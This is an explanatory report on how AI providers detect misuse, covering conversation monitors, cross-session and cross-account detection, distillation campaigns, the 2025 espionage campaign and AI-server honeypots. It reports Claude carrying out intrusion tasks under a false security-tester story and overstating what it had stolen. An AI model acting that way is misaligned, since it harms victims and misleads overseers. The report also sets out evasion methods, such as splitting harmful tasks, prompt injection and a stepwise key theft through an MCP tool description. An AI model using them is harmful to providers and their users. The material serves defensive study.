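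One way to reduce the conflict is to use a second kind of evidence. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that first collects runs of similar queries, using a loose threshold and some hidden randomness, and then analyzes how the classifier's confidence changed during each run. An attacker chooses each query in response to the last answer, so the confidence tends to drift, whereas frames from a fixed camera resemble each other but don't depend on the classifier's answers. The detector checks for this drift with the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether the values in a series depend on earlier values.

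Lee and colleagues mixed attacks into streams that contained 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The table shows average results over five attacks.

| Detector | Attack queries caught, small pictures | False positive rate, small pictures | Attack queries caught, large pictures | False positive rate, large pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
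| Blacklight, stricter settings | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity and drift together | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight did much worse here than in its own tests, mainly because of the camera stills. The new detector was slower than Blacklight, needing 20 to 45 queries to identify an attack. Its false positive rate of 6% on large pictures is still too high for a provider to act on every alarm. The tests did not include a car approaching a sign. That case could be difficult because the pictures would be similar and the classifier's confidence would probably rise steadily as the sign grew larger.

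### Judging a whole conversation

People who use a language model to prepare an attack on somebody else may send queries that have little in common. A phishing kit, for example, needs a login page, an email and somewhere to host the page, all of which web developers ask for too. A detector has to assess what the pieces could do together, because one that measures only the similarity between queries would miss the connection.

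Providers can use a monitor, usually another language model, to read a conversation and score how suspicious it is. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) extends the term "stateful defence" to monitors that consider one user's past queries and answers together and block the user if these amount to misuse.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 versions of such monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. In others, a tool returned text containing a malicious instruction (prompt injection). Each monitor scored transcripts from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones.

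They also measured timing. A flag counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved the user's or attacker's overall goal. The table gives results for one monitor model, Gemma 4.

| What the monitor does | Split tasks caught | Well timed | Injections caught | Well timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
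| Reads everything and judges the combined intent | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then judges them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

A monitor that read the whole conversation caught many tasks split across messages that the latest message alone did not reveal. But the monitor that judged combined intent could not distinguish agents that obeyed an injected instruction from agents that ignored it, probably because the malicious text appears in both kinds of transcript. A monitor could tell them apart by judging the agent's actions.

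Most badly timed flags on split tasks came too early. Pramod and colleagues looked at 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened. They give early flags no credit because stopping an agent at that point would disrupt legitimate work. A provider that wants to know who is preparing an attack may still find an early flag a useful reason to keep watching, though it would be weak grounds for a ban.

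With most models, even monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong. However, a person who keeps making harmful requests may be worth investigating even if the model refuses them all.

A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for a large service. One model wrote all the agents' messages in the benchmark, and language models labelled where the harm in split tasks began. When two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The benchmark also does not test attackers who try to evade the monitor.

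### Adding up separate conversations

A conversation monitor loses all earlier context when the user opens a new conversation. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, and counted an attempt as successful if the model supplied at least half of the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when the whole project was in one message, 26% when it was spread over a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Two of the models were no more vulnerable when the project was divided.

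Their detector, also called Magnet, records what a user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the user's records, so that a component counts as present if it appeared in any conversation. With a list of four components, it might go like this:

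| Conversation | Components found | User's total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 2, about cooking | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 |

If the provider sets the threshold at three components, Magnet raises an alarm after the fourth conversation. It counts each component only once, and harmless conversations do not reduce the total.

In a test with 336 user histories, a monitor that judged each conversation separately had a precision of 96.2% but caught only 44.6% of attacks. Magnet caught 75.0%, with a precision of about 95% and a false positive rate of 3.6%. Half of the histories were attacks, so precision would be far lower among real users, few of whom are attackers.

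Magnet finds only attacks whose components experts have already listed, which gives it the same weakness as signature detection. Isak and Dressman also assume that each attacker uses one account. Components never expire, so a web developer who uses a model every day for two years could collect most of a phishing kit through ordinary work. If the provider deleted old components, it would flag fewer honest users but lose track of patient attackers.

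*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a method that searches a user's history for queries that seem to serve the same hidden goal, even if their wording differs, and passes them to a classifier. The method is meant to select cases for review, not to be a complete defence. The researchers had no access to a provider's logs, so they could not tell how often people actually split harmful projects into separate queries.

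### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a division in a real operation. A group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's software broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also pretended to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences.

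Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. It writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but does not say which rule or measurement was involved. It describes two patterns, visible only across multiple queries, that it used afterwards to work out what had happened. At the peak of the attack, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, which is too fast for a person. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to someone.

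Anthropic detected the campaign too late for some victims. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and in at least one the group had Claude search a company's databases for valuable information. The account doesn't give the date of the first malicious request, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic took ten days to establish its full extent and banned accounts as it identified them.

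Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state but publishes no evidence for this. It could see only how the group used Claude, so it could not tell whether the group also used other models. Claude's reports were also unreliable, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. A provider that relied on them alone would overestimate the damage, so it has to check with the supposed victims.

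Anthropic notified affected organisations but does not say how many honest customers the same detection method flagged. It later announced that it was improving its classifiers for cyber misuse and developing prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Honest users who look like attackers

The group's cover story was plausible because real security testers do much the same work. They scan networks, test stolen passwords and exploit flaws, often with the same open-source tools that this group used. The difference is permission, which usually leaves no trace in the queries. Other honest users are also easy to mistake for attackers:

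| Honest user | What looks suspicious | What could help to clear the user |
|---|---|---|
| Security tester | Scans, exploits and password tests | Written permission from the target's owner |
| Safety researcher | Many versions of a request that the model refuses | A registered research project |
| Camera system | Thousands of nearly identical pictures | Confidence that does not drift in response to earlier answers |
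| Coding agent | Several requests a second, day and night | Work confined to its owner's code and systems |
| Web developer | A login page, email software and hosting instructions | Pages that belong to the developer's own customers |

Rapid querying has become a weaker warning sign as more people use agents for ordinary work. The later steps of an intrusion are more informative. A port scan is routine in a security test, but a request to sort stolen data by its value to an intelligence service is harder to explain. However, that request comes only after the intruder has the data.

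A provider can match its response to the strength of the evidence. Before it closes an account, it could reject a single query, ask the customer for proof of the target owner's permission, or restrict certain functions. Asking for proof is slower than an automatic ban, and an attacker can forge a contract, but the provider can check the contract with the owner.

### What it costs to keep the queries

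All of these methods require the provider to keep some record of its customers' queries. Chen and colleagues warned that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Their detector stores vectors instead of images, which also saves space. Blacklight stores only partial hashes and is meant to delete them every day or two. This protects customers better, but if an attacker spread similar queries over several weeks, most of the earlier hashes would be deleted before Blacklight could match them to later queries.

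Language models make the problem harder because people discuss their health, work and relationships with them, and a monitor usually needs the text to judge what a request means. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists consent, retention periods, access controls and auditing among the questions a provider would have to settle before searching users' histories. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance and warn that false alarms could interrupt honest people's work or expose their conversations to human reviewers.

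A detector like Magnet could store less text by deleting the conversations and keeping only its list of components, which would reduce each user's record to a few hundred ones and zeros. But these records would still mark some people as partway towards an attack, and without the conversations, neither the user nor an analyst could check whether the language model had marked a component by mistake. Keeping only the suspicious conversations would allow such checks, but the detector would then store more about the people it may have wrongly flagged.

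Storing queries also creates a target for theft. An intruder who reaches an inference server may see the conversations in progress, but one who reaches the monitor's archive could read months of past conversations. The provider therefore has to protect the archive at least as well as the servers and limit which of its own staff can search it.

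## How are campaigns spread over thousands of accounts recognised?

A detector that follows one customer's history misses a campaign that the customer splits between many accounts. Companies that train a model on a rival's answers, against the rival's terms, have a strong reason to split their campaigns this way. This kind of training, called distillation, is a standard technique that AI companies also use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

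In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but someone who used Claude for work every day could easily send 670 messages in two months.

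### Why limits on single accounts fail

A campaign can send more requests under a per-account limit by using more accounts. With 24,000 accounts and a limit of 100 requests a day for each, it could send 2.4 million requests a day and reach 16 million within a week. Halving the limit would delay the campaign by another week, unless its operators doubled their accounts, and would also halve the number of requests that honest heavy users could send. Limits mainly make a campaign more expensive, because accounts cost money.

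The average per account also varied widely between campaigns. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, so each sent more than 3,400 on average. Some later campaigns used their accounts even more heavily. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that traffic Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. If all of them were active, each sent around 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds. A limit on each account could catch that. But Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to American lawmakers, also attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used over 25,000 accounts. Those accounts averaged only about 26 exchanges a day each.

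Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well either. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers. An account in such a network can have an ordinary-looking history because some of its requests came from those customers.

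### Building a graph of accounts

Researchers who look for fake accounts on social media face a similar problem. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes their main assumption that genuine users show some individuality, so a group of accounts without it may be coordinating. One method builds a graph linking users to their actions, then looks for users whose actions overlap unusually, giving less weight to actions that are common across the platform.

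An AI provider can do the same with traits such as a payment card, a network address, a software trace or a prompt template. A simple way to weight a trait is log₁₀(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts on the service and *n* is the number that have the trait. Suppose a service has a million accounts:

| Trait | Accounts with the trait | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A payment card | 10 | 5 |
| A prompt template for data analysis | 100 | 4 |
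| The text of a course assignment | 100 | 4 |
| A proxy service's address | 1,000 | 3 |
| A reseller's payment card | 1,000 | 3 |
| The same reseller's address | 1,000 | 3 |
| A university's address | 10,000 | 2 |
| A popular version of some software | 100,000 | 1 |

The provider adds up the weights of the traits that two accounts share, and links the accounts if the total is at least 6.

| Accounts | Shared traits | Total | Linked |
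|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Payment card, prompt template, software | 10 | Yes |
| B and C | Prompt template, proxy address, software | 8 | Yes |
| A and C | Prompt template, software | 5 | No |
| D and E, two students | University address, assignment, software | 7 | Yes |
| F and G, customers of a reseller | Reseller's card and address, software | 7 | Yes |

A and C are in the same cluster because both have a link to B. The graph therefore contains three clusters, and only the one with A, B and C is a distillation campaign. Raising the threshold to 8 would remove the students and the reseller's customers, but it would also miss a campaign whose operators used a separate card and address for every account.

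A better way to separate the clusters is to look at what each one does as a whole:

| | Campaign | University course | Honest reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at four in the morning | About the same as at noon | Almost none | Depends on the customers |
| Prompts | Thousands of variations on a few templates | One assignment, replaced every week or two | Different for each customer |
| Subjects | A few skills that are useful for training a model | The course | Almost anything |

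The most difficult cluster is a proxy service with one distiller among many other customers. Its cards and addresses link all of its accounts, so banning the whole cluster would cut off everyone who uses the service. The provider may have to judge individual requests instead, because the same account can carry requests from both the distiller and other customers.

### Comparing prompts and timing

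Software can find near-identical prompts by cutting each prompt into overlapping three-word sequences and calculating what share of them two prompts have in common. A 40-word prompt contains 38 such sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them, so the two versions share 35 of 41 distinct sequences, or 85%. Two unrelated prompts would share almost none. An operator can defeat this measure by having a language model reword every prompt. The provider then has to compare meanings, using vectors like those Chen and colleagues used for pictures.

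Combining text with timing helps. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system for finding fake reviews that adds a language model's representation of each review's text to a graph of the reviews. It can pick out accounts that post at the same times and write in a similar way. Students with the same deadline would also match in both timing and text, but only for a few days.

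Chance links are a serious problem at this scale. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If only one harmless pair in a million reached the threshold, the graph would contain 500,000 false links, and a few of those can join separate clusters. Investigators can reduce these errors by adding an account to a cluster only if it has links to several members.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes first measuring how far overall activity in each interval departs from normal, without looking at identities, and only then checking which accounts took part. An AI provider could adapt this by finding the hours with unusually many requests for written-out reasoning, then looking for accounts that are repeatedly active in those hours. The evidence of unusual activity would then not depend on which accounts share an address.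 The paper presents the method as a supplement to graphs and other evidence.

### The three companies Anthropic named

Anthropic had to show that accounts belonged together and also work out who controlled them, which called for partly different evidence.

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries were for | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
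| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Shared payments and coordinated timing show that accounts have a common operator, but not who the operator is. Metadata is more important for identifying the operator. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

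Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account and several routes to the model. Accounts opened in different ways have fewer traits in common, so they are harder to link in any graph.

The content of the queries also helped reveal the campaigns. One prompt Anthropic gives as an example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with full reasoning. A real analyst might write that, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces material for training a model to reason.

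Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest developers also switch to new models, but it would be odd for hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers to switch at the same time.

After the discovery, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. A provider therefore can't exempt an account from checks just because it appears to belong to a university. Anthropic did not publish how many honest accounts its methods linked by mistake.

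The accusation in February did not end the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that Anthropic later attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February. Some of the increase could come from better detection. In October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99%, and that its classifiers might block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. On a service with 100 million harmless requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 blocked by mistake.

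### The American advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, issued advisory AA26-251A. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies make three recommendations:

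1. Providers should look for abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
2. They should subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. AI companies, cloud platforms and API aggregators (services that resell access to many models) should compare what they see.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), CyberInsider and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) list the agencies' indicators, almost all of which also fit some honest customers.

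| Indicator | Honest use that looks the same |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A coding agent or a customer-service bot |
| A new subscription that runs at its maximum at once | A developer with a deadline, or a company that has just changed provider |
| Traffic on a personal subscription that would suit a large company | One programmer who runs many agents |
| An unusual ratio of subscription use to API use | A small firm that is moving from chat to its own software |
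| One account on many network addresses | A traveller, or jobs that run on rented cloud machines |
| Several accounts with similar registration and payment details | A university department, a family or a reseller |
| Coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts | A company whose scheduled jobs all start on the hour |
| A sudden change in identifying metadata | A software update or a new office network |
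| Thousands or millions of queries on one topic | A benchmark, or a firm that is sorting its archive |
| Frequent switching between models | An AI gateway that picks the cheapest model for each request |

These indicators are weaker than they look because few new subscriptions belong to a campaign. Suppose that 80% of a campaign's new subscriptions run at their maximum on the first day, while only 2% of honest ones do. If one new subscription in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, the rule will flag about 250 honest customers for every distiller. Indicators that concern several accounts are more useful, particularly when accounts with no apparent connection share payment details and also ask for the same narrow skill.

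Changing the answers given to suspected distillers is the most contentious recommendation. The agencies advise providers not to tell these users, because they would then switch to another account, but want safety researchers and outside evaluators to know about the changes. Anthropic had already silently degraded some answers from Claude Fable 5. Goargula AI News (2026) reports that the company apologised in June, after researchers and competitors objected that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. Anthropic promised to send suspicious queries visibly to an older model instead.

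That objection is strong because the indicators are so ambiguous. An honest customer can appeal against a ban, but not against a change they don't know about. Secrecy may also do less to stop distillers than the agencies hope. According to CyberInsider, distillers check the quality of the answers for signs that a provider has altered them, which few ordinary customers do.

### What providers gain by sharing indicators

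Suppose a campaign sends 10,000 suspicious requests a day to each of four companies, and each company investigates only clusters that send more than 25,000 a day. No company would investigate based on its own data, but if they pooled their data, they would see 40,000 requests a day from the same addresses.

Sharing can also reveal links that no single company could find. The agencies write that the campaigns automatically move to another route when a provider blocks one. Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios similarly accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to switch rapidly between access methods. If, after every ban, traffic stops at one company and similar traffic starts at another within minutes, this is unlikely to be a coincidence, but only someone with both companies' records could notice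 it. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case in July in much the same way.

Help Net Security's list of what companies could share includes network addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic already gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. ASIS International reports that the White House also plans to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. But SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established way to exchange such information, and that the advisory does not specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have.

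Privacy law is one obstacle to sharing account details between companies, because a network address or a payment record can identify a person. Companies could exchange hashes of these details and look for matches, but hashing protects network addresses poorly. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone could hash them all and find which one produced a given hash. Adding a secret key to the hash would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the other participants, who would also hold the key. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree on which customers to refuse may appear to be organising a boycott.

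The companies also have commercial reasons to hold back. Query volumes show how much business a company does and which models its customers like. Cloud platforms and aggregators earn money from heavy traffic, so they may not be keen to investigate it.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly puts a university's address on the list, the university could lose access to every major model on the same day. A shared indicator is therefore a better reason to examine an account than to close it. Shared indicators also go out of date quickly, because a proxy service can change its addresses within hours.

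### Is it an attack?

A customer who distils a model through a paid account violates the terms of use but does not break into the provider's systems. Those systems work as designed and return only answers that the provider agreed to sell. In these campaigns, the customer often also gets round identity and regional checks. The word "fraudulent" partly reflects Anthropic's own sales policy, because a Chinese laboratory would have to hide its identity to use Claude even for ordinary work.

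The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that distillation is not obviously illegal. It agrees with the agencies that getting round access controls differs from collecting data from the open web, but argues that the difference is smaller than the advisory implies. Johnson points out in CyberScoop that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own use of other people's work. They have also distilled each other's models. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

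China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards because American companies had distilled Chinese models, and called the geographic restrictions in American companies' terms unfair. The state newspaper Global Times reproduces the statement in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The spokesperson's points about distillation in general are reasonable, but they don't settle whether Chinese companies used networks of false accounts. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that an earlier statement about Moonshot's model Kimi K3 both denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

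The companies have said little. TechInformed found no public response from the three companies when Anthropic accused them in February, and The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek has previously said it trained its V3 model on data from the web and did not intentionally use text generated by OpenAI's models. That statement does not cover Claude or DeepSeek's later models.

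The accusers also have something to gain. Many companies prefer cheaper Chinese models to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has also long supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Critics cite Chinese progress as proof that the limits have failed, and Anthropic argues that distillation explains some of that progress. These interests are a good reason to want evidence that others can examine, though they don't make Anthropic's figures false.

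### What outsiders can check

Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the advisory offers no evidence. The agencies do describe the companies, models and methods in some detail, but they don't provide the records that would connect particular accounts to a company. SecureWorld adds that the agencies present no direct evidence for their judgement that the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic's report, where some of its details, such as MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours, first appeared.

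Outsiders can at least compare the advisory with public release dates, and some of its claims do not match them. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 that DeepSeek released later, but then their dates are wrong. They also list OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but that model is open-weight, so nobody needs a false account to learn from it.

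The timing makes it possible that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as has been claimed, but doesn't show that it did. Fable was in use by 11 June 2026 and K3 was released on 16 July, so Moonshot had at least five weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

If a company has published a model's weights, anyone can test whether the model writes like Claude or introduces itself as Claude. This is weak evidence, because the model could have learned from the many Claude answers on the web. The provider's logs would be much stronger evidence. Without publishing any customer's conversations, an independent auditor could check how many accounts shared each card or address, whether their traffic was correlated, and whether the metadata leads to the named companies.

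## What can decoys reveal about attackers before they strike?

Detectors that search customers' accounts for attackers have to find a few dishonest people among many honest ones. A decoy avoids most of this difficulty because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost any contact is worth examining.

A honeypot imitates a whole system and shows how intruders behave. A honeytoken is a false credential that a defender leaves where a thief might look, such as in a settings file. It opens nothing, but any attempt to use it raises an alarm, which shows that someone has read the file. In July 2026, an agent found and tested Hugging Face tokens the day before the attack reached the company's own machines. If one of them had been a honeytoken, it could have raised an alarm that day, although researchers who look for leaked keys may also test them.

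Decoys produce fewer false alarms because the base rate of attacks is much higher among the activity they record. In the earlier example, a good detector raised about 10,000 false alarms a day. Suppose the same company puts a honeypot on its internal network, and five machines contact it in a year. Four contacts come from misconfigured software or the company's own security scans, and one from an intruder. The precision is only 20%, but the staff have just five alarms to examine all year.

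A honeypot on the public internet gets far more visitors. Companies and universities scan the whole internet to count servers or look for flaws, and their scans reach decoys too. Contact with a public honeypot therefore shows that somebody is looking, but not that they plan to attack.

### How many AI servers can a scanner find?

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to look for 15 kinds of software for running or building on AI models. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services. Nearly half (155,423) ran Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Over 40% of all the services used unencrypted connections.

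Hou and colleagues also sent requests to a sample of 384 Ollama servers, and 309 of them (80%) answered without asking for a password. Three quarters listed their models, and more than half responded to requests to generate text. Other software was better protected. For two popular chat interfaces, Open WebUI and Jan, fewer than 2% of the sampled services responded.

The survey probably overstates the number of live machines. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public IPv4 addresses every day for a year and counted the Ollama servers that answered. Their highest daily count was 16,821, on 25 April 2025, about a ninth of the number FOFA had listed five days earlier. A search engine like FOFA may keep entries for servers that have gone, or list one machine many times. In the FOFA data, for example, 6,206 services under a single domain shared two addresses. The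 daily count could be too low, because the scan checked only Ollama's usual port from one location. Either count may include honeypots, since a good honeypot answers like a real server.

Over the year, Xu and colleagues found 152,137 different addresses, 26% of which answered on only one day. Attackers' lists of targets must therefore go out of date quickly, which gives attackers a reason to keep scanning.

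### InferD: a fake AI server with stored replies

*InferD*, which Hicham Hammouchi and Gabriele Lenzini developed at the University of Luxembourg, imitates nine kinds of self-hosted AI software, including Ollama and the gateway LiteLLM. Visitors find these through open ports. It also imitates the interfaces of commercial providers, to attract people who already hold a stolen key. Hammouchi and Lenzini designed it to observe five classes of adversary:

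| Class | Typical behaviour | What InferD recorded in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate scanners | Send a few fixed requests to every server and rarely return | 71% of addresses sent a single request |
| Fingerprinters | Catalogue models, software versions and key formats | Many requests for lists of models |
| Credential abusers | Try stolen or guessed keys | No use of a honeytoken |
| Exploit operators | Send code written for a particular flaw | 601 requests carrying a credential-stealing program |
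| Agentic actors | Hold long sessions, call tools, or feed the replies to a model | No tool sessions of several steps |

InferD never runs a model, a rule its developers call "deception without inference". It holds 40 to 60 ready-made replies for requests to generate text and 15 to 20 for requests to list models. For each request, it picks a reply and varies a few details, such as the token count. If a visitor asks it to download a model or run a command, it records the request and returns a plausible answer without doing either. The operating system also blocks new outgoing connections, so even an attacker who exploited a bug in InferD could not use it to attack somebody else.

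Some other honeypots use a language model to write their replies. Hammouchi and Lenzini decided against this because a model costs money to run, gives answers that are hard to reproduce, and can be manipulated by visitors. InferD uses stored replies instead, so it can't answer questions that require reasoning.

InferD ran unadvertised on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026, and the first probes arrived within hours. It recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Addresses that sent a single request produced about 7% of the traffic. The remaining 680 or so sent an average of 33 requests each, so their requests are better evidence of what visitors wanted.

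### What requests for lists of models reveal

Requests for the list of models or the server's main page made up 64% of the traffic. A visitor can use the list of models to see what a server could be useful for. At the imitation Ollama server, visitors mostly named models from the Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen families, many of them small enough to run on a home graphics card. Hammouchi and Lenzini infer that the visitors wanted cheap computing capacity, not the most capable models. But people mainly use Ollama for small models, so the researchers' choice of decoy partly determined this result.

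Another campaign focused more on commercial models. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on the security company's Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days. They tried more than 73 model endpoints, including ones for Claude and GPT-4o, mostly with harmless messages such as "hi" or a question about the number of American states. An ordinary Ollama server cannot run Claude, so the visitors were probably looking for misconfigured gateways that would let them use someone else's paid account.

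GreyNoise concludes that a professional group was building a list of targets. It bases this partly on the fact that both addresses had long been used to exploit software flaws. Another campaign in the same data tried to make servers contact callback services, and GreyNoise attributes it to security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers on the security company's imitation LiteLLM gateways tried a well-known default key and asked the model to state its name. The answer could help them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. According to Wiz, attackers look for models and credentials in the same round of reconnaissance.

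*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces the process as far as the sale of access. Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. After scanners found a server, machines that Cohen and Fogel link to an online marketplace called silver.inc tested it, on average two to eight hours later. The marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%. One of GreyNoise's two addresses is in the range that Cohen and Fogel attribute to this operation. That supports GreyNoise's interpretation, though unrelated customers of a hosting company can have neighbouring addresses.

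### Stolen keys in an ordinary reply

The credential-stealing program came from three addresses, all of which sent it to InferD's imitation LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. It has a function that tests a new tool by starting it with a command from the user. On a vulnerable gateway, the theft would work like this:

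1. The attacker asks the gateway to test a tool and supplies a Python program as the command.
2. The gateway starts the program, which searches running processes for about 80 named settings that often hold secrets. It then searches configuration files and tries to obtain more credentials from the cloud provider.
3. The gateway asks the program which tools it offers.
4. The program replies with an invented tool and puts the stolen keys in its description.
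5. The gateway returns the description to the attacker as part of the test result.

InferD ran none of this, so Hammouchi and Lenzini reconstructed the later steps from the program's code.

A monitor that checks only for strange outgoing connections would miss the last step, because the attacker opens the connection and the gateway replies. An egress rule that allows only replies to incoming requests would let this reply through. The reply need not be unusually large, since a hundred 100-character keys take up only 10 kilobytes. The program makes some outgoing connections in the second step, but they go to cloud services that a gateway may contact in normal operation.

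Defenders have better ways to detect the theft. A host sensor could record the gateway starting Python. Software could search the gateway's replies for strings that resemble keys, until thieves start to encode them. A honeytoken among the gateway's settings would raise an alarm when a thief tried to use it, however it had left the network.

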